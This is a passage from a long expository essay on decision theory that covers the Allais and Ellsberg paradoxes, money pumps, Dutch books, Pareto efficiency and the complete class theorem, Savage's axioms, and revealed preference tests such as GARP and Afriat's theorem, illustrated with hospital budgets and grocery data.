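The essay's examples are less convincing than its logic. It defends the Allais answers on the grounds that it is reasonable to take more risk when the rest of the gamble gives you a safety net. A commenter pointed out that people do the opposite in Allais's version. They play safe when the 89% chance shared by both options pays $1 million, and take the risk when it pays nothing.

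Another example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme that Ole Peters and his colleagues developed. Its agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when each bet multiplies its wealth. A commenter replied that an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would make the same bets, and it satisfies Independence by construction. The essay's author answered that the two agents choose differently when bets add to wealth instead of multiplying it. Another commenter thought the theory fails Completeness, because it has no common scale for comparing the two kinds of bet. Showing that this agent carries out its plans wouldn't establish that it needs to violate Independence, because agents that satisfy Independence carry out their plans too.

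Hammond's result still leaves the gap the essay identifies. Suppose an agent follows Buchak's theory, knows all the offers in advance and sticks to the plan it likes best. It would never choose a dominated plan, because it prefers the better one from the start. The agent is therefore coherent even though it violates Independence. Someone could still say that it acts irrationally after the toss, but not show that it has needlessly lost anything.

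### The feeling of certainty

People who give the common answers to Allais often say that certainty is worth something in itself. Yudkowsky agrees that certainty can help you plan, but says this benefit should grow smoothly as a chance approaches 100%, and that a minute isn't long enough to plan much. He also accepts that you might value the feeling of certainty, though he doubts it should outweigh millions of dollars.

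Suppose $1 million has a utility of 0.85 without the feeling of calm. The feeling must add more than 0.05 for you to choose the certain million over a 90% chance of $5 million. That means a minute of calm must be worth more to you than an extra five percentage points of chance at $5 million.

Yudkowsky thinks that valuing such a feeling takes you outside the expected-utility formalism. Thornley instead treats getting $0 with the disappointment of having missed a sure million as a different outcome from getting $0 when you expected nothing, so the common answers needn't violate Independence. As with Maurice's fear of looking cowardly, this explanation is worth accepting only if it predicts other choices.

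In the switch game, suppose the calm is worth 0.06 to you. If the switch stays at A, you will enjoy the calm after tails, so A is worth half of 0.91, or 0.455. B is worth only 0.45, so you should refuse to pay the first cent. Wanting the calm is therefore a reason to leave the switch alone, and it can't justify paying twice.

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* suggested a different test, in which the money goes to a good cause and you never find out what happened. This removes the disappointment, so anyone who was only avoiding disappointment should now choose consistently. Another commenter said they would still choose the certain million and then the smaller chance of five million, because they wanted the charity to have something to work with. Disappointment can't explain that person's choices.

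### When nobody knows the odds

All these lotteries have stated probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are either black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second that they think it is more likely. These people seem to dislike ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities.

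Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that you can pump money out of someone who chooses this way, contrary to the claim in the online essay *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*. Their proof is short enough to follow with four tickets.

Imagine a fair coin toss and one ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. There are four tickets, for heads, tails, red and black, and each pays $100 if its result comes up. You prefer the heads ticket to the red ticket, and the tails ticket to the black ticket. Now suppose someone will tell you whether the coin and the ball match, where heads matches red and tails matches black.

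- If they match, the heads ticket and the red ticket win or lose together, so you no longer prefer heads to red. Likewise, you no longer prefer tails to black.
- If they don't match, the red ticket wins exactly when the tails ticket does, and the black ticket wins exactly when the heads ticket does. If you would then like tails at least as much as heads, you would like red at least as much as heads. If you would like heads more, you would like black more than tails.

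You therefore know in advance that one of your original preferences will disappear, whatever you hear. Suppose it is your preference for heads over red. You hold a heads ticket that carries a $1 fee. You can pay another dollar to keep it and hear nothing. Otherwise you'll learn whether the coin and ball match, and then you can swap your ticket for a red one with no fee.

After hearing the news, you would swap tickets to avoid the fee. But for now you prefer the heads ticket to the red ticket, even with $2 to pay. So you pay the extra dollar, in effect to avoid hearing the news, although you could have refused the offer, listened and kept your ticket.

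The proof assumes that your preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after you hear the news. It also assumes that once you have ruled out a possibility, what a ticket would have paid in that case doesn't matter. This is weaker than Independence, which people who dislike ambiguity would reject. The pump also requires that you dislike ambiguity enough to pay something to avoid it, so it doesn't work if you use ambiguity only to break ties.

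Elga and Gustafsson give another version of the pump, which exploits people who choose afresh at each step. An agent that keeps to a plan can again escape, a reply they attribute to Buchak among others. They also say that to conclude from the pump that this attitude is irrational, you would have to show that suitable agents without it are safe, and answer the many objections to treating exploitable preferences as irrational.

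*On The Independence Axiom* defends Ellsberg's subjects by arguing that ambiguity lowers the average growth rate of your wealth. The essay gives the growth rate as p·log(1+f) + (1−p)·log(1−f), where f is the fraction of your wealth you stake and p is the probability that you win. It says that this curves downwards as p rises, but with f fixed it is a straight line in p, so uncertainty about p does not change the average growth rate. The essay also says, correctly, that knowing the odds helps you choose how much to bet, but Ellsberg's tickets have a fixed prize and there is only one draw.

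Bradley (2015) proposes a different explanation, in which you value chances themselves, and they may have diminishing marginal utility. If so, Ellsberg's pattern is compatible with Bayesian decision theory. As with the feeling of certainty, a tester would have to list these chances as outcomes beforehand.

### A chance too small to matter

The case for Continuity is much weaker. Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump for it, and he notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that it relies on all three of the other axioms. Anyone who can avoid the pumps for Completeness or Independence can therefore avoid this one too.

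Suppose someone compares options first by her chance of surviving the day, and by money only when that chance is the same. She prefers living with an extra dollar to living with her present savings, and prefers living with her present savings to dying. Continuity requires her to accept some small enough chance of death in exchange for the dollar, but she would refuse any chance, however small.

It's hard to see how anyone could exploit her. She can compare any two lotteries, her preferences are transitive, and mixing the same lottery into both options in the same proportion doesn't change them. After a coin toss, she still wants what she planned before it. If one plan gives her more money and no less chance of survival, she takes it. She is coherent, but no single utility function represents her preferences, because the utility of survival would have to be infinitely larger than the utility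 of a dollar.

Asking her questions also can't prove that she violates Continuity. If she refuses a one-in-a-million risk of death for a dollar, she might still accept one in a billion, and however many risks she refuses, she might accept a smaller one. But a single acceptance would show that she doesn't mean what she says. For example, if she crosses a road to save a dollar on bread, knowing that this slightly raises her risk of dying, money matters more to her than she admits.

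### Probabilities that add up to more than one

When nobody states the odds, a test of risky choices also depends on the agent's own probabilities. Those can be incoherent by themselves, as a Dutch book shows. In Yudkowsky's example, you think a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. He offers you a trade in which you give him one apple and get back 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails. You value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so you accept and are certain to lose 0.2 apples.

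You also lose out if your probabilities for all the possible results add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, you'll value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.99 and refuse to give one apple for it. To avoid both losses, your probabilities have to add up to exactly 1. The argument assumes that you weigh outcomes by numbers of some kind and that you want more apples.

The rule that your probabilities for heads and tails must add up to 100% constrains your beliefs, not your goals. Whether the example uses money, bread or hours of sleep, you would fix the inconsistency by changing the 60% or the 70%, not by changing what you want. You can even believe that the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, as long as you give tails the other 1%.

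## Testing whether spending can be rearranged to get more of everything

The previous tests looked for clashes between an agent's preferences, and most needed a trader to exploit the clash. Another kind of test checks whether the agent could have got more than it did with the same resources. This test doesn't need anyone to exploit the agent, and the agent would benefit from being shown the better plan.

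The fruit trader in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Alice, starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| | Apples | Oranges | Apples per orange in this trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 | |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

If she had refused every trade, she would have the same orange and three more apples. As long as she wants more apples, she has lost out, no matter how much she likes oranges.

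Her trades also don't fit any single exchange rate. The first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2. Yudkowsky claims that if no set of relative values explains someone's trades, different trades would have left them with more. This is nearly right, but it needs a condition about how things can be divided.

### A hospital budget

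In an experiment from 2000, people read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most of them were angry with Robert for even considering the choice. But other hospital spending saves lives too, so Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a list of options. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and saves 100 lives, or $100 per life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, or about $33,000 per life. The transplant saves one life for $1 million.

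Suppose Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could do the reverse, save two more people and have $900,000 left. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to behave as if a life had a price, accepting whatever saves lives for less and rejecting whatever costs more. He needn't have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and rejects everything above $600,000, and no option falls in between, his choices are equally consistent with a price of $510,000 or $590,000.

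Robert might also value some patients more than others. If one child matters as much to him as five old people, he will move $100,000 from saving 8 old people to saving 2 children, and the number of lives saved will fall by six. You can then no longer tell whether he is wasting money by counting lives, but you can still ask whether he could have saved more of one group without saving fewer of the other.

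### Two wards

Suppose Robert has $100,000 to spend in each of two wards. In ward X the money saves 2 children or 8 elderly patients. In ward Y it saves 3 children or 6 elderly patients.

| Plan | Children saved | Elderly patients saved |
|---|---|---|
| Children in X, elderly in Y | 2 | 6 |
| Elderly in X, children in Y | 3 | 8 |
| Children in both | 5 | 0 |
| Elderly in both | 0 | 14 |

The first plan is a mistake whatever Robert thinks about children and the elderly, because the second saves more of both for the same money.

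Let r be the number of elderly patients who matter as much to him as one child. Choosing the children in X means that 2r is at least 8, so r is at least 4. Choosing the elderly in Y means that 6 is at least 3r, so r is at most 2. The first plan makes both choices, so no value of r fits it. The second plan reverses both choices, so any value of r from 2 to 4 fits it.

The waste comes from saving children in X, where each child saved means four fewer elderly patients saved. In Y, each child saved means only two fewer. If Robert is going to save some children and some elderly patients, he should save the children in Y.

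The other two plans aren't wasteful. An administrator with a rate of 5 would save children in both wards, and one who counted every life equally would save the elderly in both.

### Finding the weights

A graph with children along the bottom and elderly patients up the side shows why an efficient plan always fits some exchange rate. If Robert can split the money within each ward, and fractions of a patient are read as averages, the results he can achieve fill a region whose outer edge runs straight from (0, 14) to (3, 8) and then straight to (5, 0). The region is convex, meaning that if he can achieve two results, he can also achieve every result on the line between them.

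Now take a Pareto-optimal plan, such as (3, 8).

1. Every result that would improve on it lies above it, to its right, or both. These results fill a quadrant with its corner at (3, 8).
2. Robert can't achieve any of them, so the quadrant and the region don't overlap.
3. Both are convex, so you can draw a straight line through (3, 8) with the region on one side and the quadrant on the other. The line has an equation of the form a × children + b × elderly = constant.
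4. No achievable result has a higher value of a × children + b × elderly than (3, 8) does. The plan therefore maximises a weighted total, with weights a and b.

Neither weight can be negative. If a were negative, moving right from (3, 8), which adds children, would lower the total. You would cross to the region's side of the line while still in the quadrant.

The edge has a corner at (3, 8), where the line can tilt to any rate from 2 to 4. Partway along either straight segment, only one rate fits. With more than two goods, the line becomes a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches the region without cutting into it. Its equation has one weight for each good.

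The converse also holds if every weight is positive. A plan that maximises the weighted total can't be dominated, because any improvement would raise the total. But if a weight is zero, a plan with the highest total can still be wasteful. An administrator who gave elderly patients no weight could get the highest total by saving five children, even if she left a paid-for box of flu vaccine for the elderly in the fridge.

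### A bet that nobody should pass up

Without convexity, an efficient choice may not be the best option under any set of weights. Suppose someone offers you a bet on a coin flip and lets you pick the side. You gain $2 if right and lose $1 if wrong, and every dollar matters equally to you.

| | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +2 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | +2 |
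| Pass | 0 | 0 |

Neither bet dominates passing, because each could lose you a dollar. But no probability makes passing the best choice. If p is the probability of heads, betting on heads is worth 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3. Betting on tails is worth 2 − 3p, which is positive when p is below 2/3. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions. Declining had the same defect in the game of naming a hidden number, but there the defect depended on having infinitely many numbers, and here it arises with only the two sides of a coin.

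The link between efficiency and weights fails here because the three results are isolated points, and passing lies below the line between the other two. If you can put half the stake on each side, you gain 50 cents however the coin lands. Passing is then dominated, and the link holds again.

If you can make only one whole bet, you could toss a coin to choose it. Abram Demski's essay *Complete Class* applies this to three actions worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1) in two possible worlds. The first action is not the best choice under any probabilities for the two worlds, and tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two gives an average of 5.5 in either world, compared with 2 for the first.

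Tossing your own coin is a weaker remedy than splitting the stake, because you can still lose a dollar. The toss counts as an improvement only if you already judge gambles with known odds by their average utility. You can then derive probabilities for events in the world, but the derivation assumes part of expected utility theory.

Averages can also mislead when goods are useful only together. Suppose a traveller in the desert has food and water for four days. If she traded them for a coin toss between ten days' food with no water and ten days' water with no food, her average of each would rise to five days' worth, but she would probably die. *A fungibility theorem* applies the Pareto argument to someone torn between several values, such as her own welfare, her family's and the survival of civilisation. The argument works only if that person welcomes any plan that raises the average of one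 value without lowering the average of another. The traveller wouldn't welcome the coin toss, so anyone applying the argument to her should count days survived rather than treat food and water as separate values.

### Projects that come only whole

Suppose Alice had stopped after her second trade, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. No single exchange rate fits both trades, because she bought oranges for 4 apples each and then sold one for 2. But if she had to take or leave each offer whole, she wasted nothing. Her alternatives were 8 apples and 1 orange, no apples and 3 oranges, or 10 apples and no oranges, and each of these has fewer apples or fewer oranges than she ended up with. She wasted something only if she could have bought just one orange for 4 apples and stopped there, which would have left her with 4 apples and 2 oranges.

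Yudkowsky notes a similar problem with Robert's budget. A project that saves 100,000 people for $200 million is a bargain at $2,000 a life, but Robert doesn't have $200 million. Or he may have $4 million left, too little for the next project, which costs $5 million and saves 15 people, so he spends it on one that saves 8. Yudkowsky thinks Robert is still acting as if he had a consistent price per life and were buying the best options he can afford.

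Even that description can fail when projects are large. Suppose Robert has $10 million and three projects to choose from. One costs $6 million and saves 7 people, and the other two cost $5 million each and save 5 people each. He saves the most lives by funding the two smaller projects, which save 10 people in total. He then pays $1 million per life while turning down a project that would save lives at about $860,000 each, so no single price per life explains his choices, even though he couldn't have saved more people with his budget.

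The discrepancy is small when the projects are small. Suppose Robert funds projects in order of cost per life saved, starting with the lowest, until the next one doesn't fit his budget. If he could fund part of that project with the money left, no other plan would save more lives on the same budget. Stopping there therefore saves fewer lives than the best possible plan, but the shortfall is less than the number that one project would have saved. With a budget of $100 million and projects that each save a handful of people, this hardly matters. When a few projects use up the whole budget, a tester who finds no consistent price should look for a better plan before concluding that money was wasted.

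### Plans that are nearly efficient

No real hospital spends its money perfectly, but if the region is convex, a nearly efficient plan still comes close to maximizing some weighted total of the goods. A plan is efficient to within ε if no available plan beats it by more than ε in every good at once. For any such plan, there are non-negative weights, adding up to 1, under which its weighted total is within ε of the highest possible.

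The proof adds one step to the previous argument. Starting from the plan's result, we increase every good by the same amount until we reach the edge of the region. This amount is at most ε. The point we reach has a supporting hyperplane, so for some set of weights it has the highest weighted total in the region. These weights add up to 1, so the original plan's total is lower by exactly the amount we added.

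Robert's wasteful plan saved 2 children and 6 elderly patients. Adding 1.2 to both numbers gives (3.2, 7.2), which lies on the edge between (3, 8) and (5, 0). The weights on that edge are 0.8 for a child and 0.2 for an elderly patient. With these weights, the wasteful plan scores 2.8 and the best plans score 4, a difference of 1.2, which is the same amount added to each number.

Every plan therefore fits some exchange rate to within some margin, and the size of that margin measures how badly someone spends. The standard is forgiving, because a better plan has to do better on every good. The administrator with the vaccine in his fridge passes with a margin of zero, since nobody could save more than five children.

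### From weights to probabilities

The columns of the table were kinds of patient in the ward example and possible states of the world in the coin bet. The same geometry gives each state a weight. If the weights are scaled to add up to 1, you can read them as probabilities, and the weighted total becomes expected utility.

Wald's complete class theorem extends this to agents that observe something before they act. In the version Demski presents, there are finitely many states and actions. The agent knows how likely each observation is in each state, and how good each action would be there. It chooses a decision rule, which specifies an action for each observation, and it may randomise. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it when you compare their averages state by state. With finitely many possible observations too, a rule is admissible if and only if it maximises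 expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance. (A complete class is a set of rules that contains something better than any rule outside it.)

Suppose a friend has glimpsed the coin before you bet. However it landed, there is a 3/4 chance that she will report it correctly.

| Rule | Average if heads | Average if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always bet on heads | 2 | −1 |
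| Always bet on tails | −1 | 2 |
| Bet on whatever she reports | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Bet on heads if she reports heads, otherwise pass | 1.5 | −0.25 |

No other single rule in the table dominates the cautious rule in the last row, but a random choice between two of them does. If you pick "always bet on heads" with probability 1/3 and "follow your friend" with probability 2/3, you average 1.5 if the coin landed heads and 0.5 if it landed tails. The cautious rule is therefore inadmissible.

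Following your friend's report is admissible, and it is the best rule if your initial probability of heads is between 1/4 and 3/4. Bayes's rule for revising probabilities gives the same limits. For example, if you start at 3/4 and she reports tails, your probability of heads falls to 1/2, and you don't mind which side you bet on. So if you avoid inadmissible rules, you act as if you had a probability and revised it correctly.

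With infinitely many actions, an admissible policy may be best only if some states have a probability of zero. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of heads and receives a penalty of p² if the coin lands tails and (1 − p)² if it lands heads. Always announcing zero is admissible, because no other announcement avoids a penalty on tails. But it is the best policy only for someone who gives heads a probability of zero.

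The theorem starts from numbers for how good each action is in each state, which is why Thornley objected that it assumes Completeness and Transitivity. Demski tries to assume less. You can make each state determine what you observe by treating errors, such as a thermometer's misreading, as part of the state. You can also start from a ranking of actions within each state and derive the numbers from preferences among gambles. He sketches how this could work without assuming Independence or Continuity, though some of the resulting utilities might then be infinite. The agent still needs a complete ranking within each state.

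Other definitions of efficiency needn't lead to probabilities over states. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare four notions of admissibility that statisticians use and prove that no two are nested, so a procedure can pass one and fail another. A supporting hyperplane that can serve as a prior establishes admissibility only in Wald's sense. Another of the four notions, designed for experimenters who may stop collecting data at any time, relies on a betting-like process whose expected value never rises.

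### When a dominated option ties

When there are finitely many states, each with positive probability, an agent who maximises expected utility never rates a dominated option as highly as the option that dominates it. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an online essay from April 2026, argues that even this minimal guarantee fails in Savage's framework, where an agent chooses among acts that each assign an outcome to every state. The essay, whose proofs are joint work with Jingni Yang, claims that anyone who satisfies Savage's axioms will be indifferent between some pair of acts even though one is at least as good in every state and better throughout an event of positive probability.

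An older example, from *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe, 1997), makes this easier to believe. An agent spreads its probability evenly over all the positive whole numbers, so the even numbers get a probability of 1/2, the multiples of seven get 1/7, and any single number gets 0. One act pays 1/n dollars if the number is n, and another pays nothing. The first act pays more whatever the number is. But it pays more than a cent only for the numbers 1 to 99, which have a total probability of zero, so it can't be worth more than a cent to the agent. The same argument works for any smaller positive amount, so the act is worth nothing and the agent is indifferent between the two.

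Standard probability theory forbids this even spread because it requires countable additivity. This means that the probabilities of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events must add up to the probability that one of them happens. Here the zeros would have to add up to 1. Savage required additivity only for finite lists. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), he knew of no argument for requiring more.

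The 2026 proof starts from the fact that Savage's axioms let you divide any event into parts with whatever share of its probability you like. You can't divide a single state, so every state must have probability zero. If you can list the states, you can take any act that leaves room for improvement and improve it in every state, by amounts whose utility shrinks towards zero as you go down the list. For any positive amount, only finitely many states gain more than that, and together they have probability zero, so the average gain is zero. The argument is sound if outcomes can improve by arbitrarily small amounts of utility.

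When there are too many states to list, as with the points on a line, the essay's proof needs an extra assumption, the axiom of constructibility, which the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Under this assumption, some event of positive probability still splits into a list of events with probability zero. The rest of the proof is the same.

Earlier work partly anticipated this result. Stinchcombe pointed out that his example works for any probability that you can divide this finely, which already covers states you can list. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that such violations are usual when utility can vary continuously. He also showed that the agent never strictly prefers the dominated act, and that no tie of this kind can arise between acts that each have finitely many possible outcomes.

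Stinchcombe calls the tie "not very much dominance", since the better act is almost certain to be better by less than any amount you name. He takes Ernest Adams's 1962 money pump more seriously. Suppose the agent spreads half of its probability evenly, as before, and divides the other half so that each number n has an overall probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. For every n, the agent is offered a bet that pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars for certain and costs 90 cents if the number is n. Each bet has a positive expected value, so the agent accepts it. Whatever the number is, the bets together pay 50 cents and cost 90. The agent is therefore certain to lose 40 cents, although the loss requires infinitely many bets.

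Several changes to the framework would prevent the tie. *Savage Without Monotonicity* lists countable additivity, an explicit dominance axiom, and limits on the acts, outcomes or states. Adding a dominance axiom while keeping everything else would produce a contradiction, so we would also have to drop another assumption. Countable additivity is the usual choice, and C. Villegas showed in 1964 how to derive it from a further condition on preferences. It leaves some sets of states without a probability, so the agent can't evaluate every conceivable act. Robert has a finite list of projects and a finite number of patients, so none of this affects him.

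### One weight for each category

We may learn little about what someone wants from a fitted exchange rate. Suppose apples cost $1, oranges cost $2, and two shoppers have $20 each. One buys 18 apples and 1 orange, and the other buys 2 apples and 9 oranges. Their tastes evidently differ, but if the shop sells fractions of a fruit, both purchases lie partway along the same budget line, and the only rate that fits either of them is the ratio of the shop's prices, 2 apples per orange. If oranges went up to $5 and both shoppers still bought some of each fruit, the rate for both would be 5 apples per orange.

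The weights are therefore local. They describe how much of one good someone would give up for a little more of another, given her budget and what she has already chosen. Robert's rate of 2 to 4 elderly patients per child applies to a budget of $100,000 for each ward. With ten times the money, he might choose a plan that fits only a rate of 10. This change in his rate isn't wasteful, because he will have only one of the two budgets and can't move money between them to save more people. The probabilities from the complete class theorem are also local, since they explain a choice from one set of rules, and a choice from a different set might require different probabilities.

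Within a single budget, the weights have to be consistent across projects. If Robert gives up four elderly patients to save a child in one ward, he shouldn't give up a child to save two elderly patients in another. But the argument doesn't limit how much more he can value one kind of patient than another. Demski shows this by replacing the possible worlds with people, so that each weight measures how much one person's interests count in a group decision. The result resembles John Harsanyi's theorem about utilitarianism. Everyone must get some weight, but requiring equal weights takes a separate argument for fairness.

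In Yudkowsky's example, Alice might value an orange at 2 apples, a plum at half an apple and a strawberry at a tenth of an apple. She would then give 4 strawberries for a plum, but not 40 for an orange and an apple. If she valued a plum at 7 apples instead, she would make different trades, but they could be just as efficient, and she would not have to change how she values oranges or strawberries.

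Each new category gives Robert another exchange rate to set. He could add 50-year-olds as a category between the children and the elderly, and value saving one of them a third as much as saving a child, or nine-tenths as much. He could also separate girls from boys. With a hundred categories, he would have ninety-nine exchange rates to set, and he could spend his budget without waste whatever positive rates he chose.

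## Checking a finite record of real choices

To judge Robert's spending, you need to know what else he could have bought. With a shopper's receipts, you can work this out from the prices, because she could have bought any basket that cost no more than the one she chose. Economists call this way of inferring preferences from purchases revealed preference, and it doesn't require asking her anything or offering her any trades.

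Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans by the kilo in two different weeks.

| | Price of rice | Price of beans | Her basket | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | 4 rice, 1 beans | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 rice, 4 beans | $9 | $6 |

She spent $18 in all, but the same two baskets would have cost $12 if she had bought each in the other week. A kilo of rice and a kilo of beans together cost $3 in either week, so with the $6 she saved she could have added a kilo of each to both baskets, for a total of 7 kilos of each food instead of 5. If she wants more of both foods and doesn't mind which basket comes first, she has followed a dominated strategy.

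Her choices also contradict each other. In week 1 she took the rice-heavy basket when the other was $3 cheaper, which suggests she preferred it. In week 2 she took the other basket when the rice-heavy one was cheaper.

### The axiom and Afriat's theorem

In a longer record, a contradiction may involve several purchases. If xₜ is the basket she bought on occasion t and pₜ is the list of prices she faced, then pₜ·xₛ is what basket xₛ would have cost at those prices.

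- xₜ R xₛ, "xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ": she bought xₜ when xₛ cost no more, so pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ.
- xₜ P xₛ, "xₜ is strictly revealed preferred to xₛ": she bought xₜ when xₛ cost less, so pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no series of her baskets has x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and also xₖ P x₁. Her choices of rice and beans violate it in two steps.

Anyone who maximises a utility function and always wants more will satisfy GARP, because otherwise some basket would have a higher utility than itself. The surprising part is the converse, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a 1964 discussion paper published in 1967. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem as the equivalence of four claims about a finite record:

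1. Some preference ranking fits the record, and under it there is always a better basket close to any given one.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers φₜ and λₜ for each purchase, with every λₜ positive, such that φₛ ≤ φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record. (Concave means that repeating the same addition to a basket never adds more utility than it did before.)

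A ranking or function fits the record if she never passed up an affordable basket that it places above the one she bought. Without the assumption that she always wants something more, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any record, including the rice and beans, just as total indifference fits any robot.

The theorem is about ranking baskets and doesn't involve probabilities. A shopper who passes behaves as if she had a utility function, but she might still give the common answers to Allais's questions.

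### Building the utility function

Given the numbers in the third claim, Afriat's function is the minimum of one linear piece per purchase:

u(x) = min over t of [φₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)].

Here φₜ is the utility of the basket she bought, and λₜ is how much utility an extra dollar would have added at the time. Suppose another shopper buys the same two baskets in the opposite weeks, spending $6 each time. She passes, because in each week the other basket cost $9. If we set both φs to 0 and both λs to 1, then for r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans,

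u(r, b) = the smaller of 2r + b − 6 and r + 2b − 6.

Both her baskets have a utility of 0. In week 1, any basket she could buy for $6 has 2r + b of at most 6, so its utility is at most 0. The other piece sets the same limit for week 2. The general proof works the same way. The inequalities ensure that each basket she bought has utility φₜ, and the piece for that purchase limits the utility of every basket she could have afforded to at most φₜ.

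Finding the numbers is harder. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) starts with the case where no two baskets ever cost the same.

1. Find a purchase at whose prices every other basket on the record cost more. There must be one. Otherwise you could step from each purchase to a basket that was cheaper at the time, and in a finite record these steps would eventually form a circle, which GARP forbids.
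2. Set that purchase aside and find numbers for the rest in the same way.
3. Give the purchase you set aside a φ low enough to satisfy the inequalities for the others, then a λ large enough to satisfy its own.

Fostel and colleagues warn against inferring much from the result. In the example, we could raise the second φ to 1, so that the second piece becomes r + 2b − 5. The function still fits, but it now ranks the rice-heavy basket above the bean-heavy one. Raising the first φ instead would reverse the ranking. Her receipts show that some utility function fits, but not which basket she likes better.

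The function's description can also grow with the record, because it needs two numbers for every purchase on top of the prices and quantities. Her tastes may still be simple. If she always spends half her money on each food, "multiply the rice by the beans" fits any number of receipts, while Afriat's construction could produce a function with a thousand pieces from a thousand receipts. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short function exists.

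### A wasteful record that passes

GARP takes each week's budget as given. Suppose prices are the same as in the first table. A shopper has $18 in week 1 and buys 8 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. In week 2 she has $9 and buys 1 kilo of rice and 4 of beans. She passes GARP because her first basket would have cost $12 in week 2, which she couldn't afford. But she spent $27 on two baskets that would have cost $18 in the opposite order, so she wasted $9 if she could have moved money between the weeks.

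Afriat's inequalities can hold only if λ, the marginal utility of money, is at least four times as large in week 2 as in week 1, so she was short of money when an extra dollar would have helped her most.

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) discusses two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a different notion of utility maximisation. This shopper violates a condition called cyclical monotonicity, which requires that she could not have spent less in total by buying the same baskets in a different order across the weeks. The condition suits a buyer who values every extra dollar equally. A tester therefore has to know whether the budgets were separate before choosing a condition.

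When goods come only in whole units, the opposite error is possible, and a shopper can violate GARP while maximising utility. This can happen if she is indifferent between two baskets and buys the more expensive one because she has no use for the change. Dziewulski and colleagues report a result by Polisson and Quah that this can't happen if she can also buy at least one good in any quantity, even if the tester never observes that good.

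### Grading the violations

A single inconsistent purchase in a hundred is enough to fail GARP, so economists also measure how bad a violation is. Afriat proposed shrinking every budget to the same fraction e of its size before checking for contradictions. His efficiency index is the largest e that removes the contradictions or, if there is no largest, the upper limit of the values that do. In the rice and beans record, the other basket always cost $6 out of a $9 budget, so the index is 2/3.

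Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed another measure. Imagine a trader who buys each basket in the week when it costs $6 and sells it to the shopper at the other week's prices for $9. He makes $6 from a shopper who spends $18, so her money pump index is 1/3. For a cycle of n purchases, the index is

Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ,

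where the basket after the last one is the first.

The two measures agree here because she overspent equally in both weeks. Suppose she had bought only 3 kilos of beans in week 2, with the same kilo of rice. That basket costs $7 in week 2 and would have cost $5 in week 1. The trader makes $4 on one sale and $1 on the other, so the money pump index is 5/16, or about 31%. Afriat's index is 6/7, which suggests a waste of only 14%, because shrinking the budgets by a seventh eliminates the smaller overspend, and that is enough to remove the contradiction.

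With three purchases, Afriat's index and the money pump index can disagree almost completely. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle in which two of the alternatives cost exactly as much as the baskets the buyer chose, while the third costs almost nothing by comparison. Shrinking the budgets by any amount breaks the cycle, so Afriat's index is a perfect 1, yet the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 100%. The money pump index better measures how much she lost, while Afriat's index better measures how small a correction would make her consistent.

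The index is also harder to compute. Checking GARP takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of purchases, but 26 purchases have about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues proved, in a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, that finding the mean or median index over all of a buyer's violations is computationally hard.

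### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied both measures to checkout records from 494 households that shopped at four stores in a large Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. They kept food categories such as cereal, coffee, eggs and ice cream, combined different sizes of the same brand, and added up each household's purchases over four-week periods. This gave each household 26 baskets, or 325 pairs of baskets to compare.

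| | Result |
|---|---|
| Households violating GARP in a pair of baskets | 395 of 494 |
| Households violating GARP in a cycle of up to four baskets | 396 of 494 |
| Median number of contradictory pairs per household | 2 |
| Mean money pump index, pairs | 6.2% |
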